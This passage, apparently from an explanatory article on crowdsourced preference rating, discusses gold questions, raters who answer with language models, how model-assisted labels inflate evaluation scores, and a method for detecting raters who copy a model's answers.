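The disguised questions separated careful raters from careless ones slightly better, as the researchers expected. But the two gaps differ by only four points, less than a third of one question out of seven, and chance could easily explain that with so few people. The other seven pairs also had fairly clear answers, so the experiment doesn't show whether people who pass gold questions are good at judging close pairs. Everyone could earn a bonus, so it also can't show that the bonus made anyone more careful.

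### Raters who ask a language model

A rater can also get gold questions right by pasting them into a chatbot. Veselovsky and colleagues estimated in 2023 that as many as 40% of the Mechanical Turk workers on a text-summarising job had used a language model. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) cites this figure. It is now mainly of historical interest, because it comes from a writing task in the early days of chatbots and doesn't measure how many raters use them to compare answers today.

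More recent research shows how much a model's suggestions can affect labels, even when raters make the final decision. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) describes an experiment in which some people saw a language model's suggestions while labelling texts on subjective questions. The researchers then tested the models against the majority labels. GPT-4 scored 0.47, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, against labels from people who had worked without help, and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. The score for Meta's Llama rose from 0.44 to 0.79. A company that tested its chatbot on labels made with the chatbot's help could therefore greatly overestimate the chatbot's quality.

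Gold questions are a weak defence against raters who answer with a language model, because they have clear answers that current models usually get right. Picking them with a reward model makes this worse, since it selects the pairs that software can already judge easily. Hidden repeats don't help much either, because a model will often give the same verdict twice.

Agreement between raters may even rise as rating quality declines, because two raters who secretly use different chatbots could agree closely with each other without showing what people think. In their 2026 study of writing style, Zamaraeva and colleagues had Claude and GPT-6-sol independently judge whether sentences disclaimed a stronger claim. The two models had a kappa of 0.85 with each other, but only 0.47 and 0.38 with the junior human rater on a smaller sample. These last two figures are probably too low because the smaller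 sample deliberately included sentences on which the models disagreed.

Zhang and colleagues propose a way to detect copying without an answer key. The company has a language model label the same items, then groups the items by the model's answer. Within each group, it measures how often a rater agrees with a colleague on the same item, then subtracts how often the rater's answer to one item matches the colleague's answer to a different one.

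Suppose the model prefers answer A on a set of pairs, and that 90% of careful people agree on half of those pairs but are evenly split on the other half.

| Rater | Agrees with a careful colleague on the same pair | Matches the colleague's answer to a different pair | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 66% | 58% | 8 points |
| Copies the model | 70% | 70% | 0 |

Ordinary agreement would rank the copier above the careful rater. The new score ranks the careful rater higher, because the copier always picks A and so matches the colleague equally often on any pair. In this example, though, it would take roughly 300 judgments to distinguish 8 points from zero with reasonable confidence.

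Zhang and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the method can identify raters who copy a model or answer at random on some items. They checked the conditions on two sets of subjective labels and five language models. The conditions held when the company and the rater used the same model, but a company may not know which model its raters use. Catching more elaborate cheating, such as raters blending their own opinion with the model's answer, requires stronger conditions, which generally did not hold. The researchers tested detection only on simulated cheaters.

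A score near zero doesn't prove cheating, either. A rater who honestly shares the model's opinions would also score close to zero, and so would one who clicks at random.

Some companies ask raters to explain their choices, and a manager might try to spot text copied from an AI model in the explanations. Zamaraeva and colleagues' study suggests this would be unreliable. Two readers judged 303 short passages from research papers and did no better than chance at telling those written by GPT models from those published in 2019. Both treated the phrase "rather than" as a sign of AI writing, so a manager who did the same might wrongly accuse a rater who often uses it.

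A company could instead include gold questions that popular language models get wrong but a careful person gets right. It would have to test these questions on each new model and replace any that the model answers correctly.
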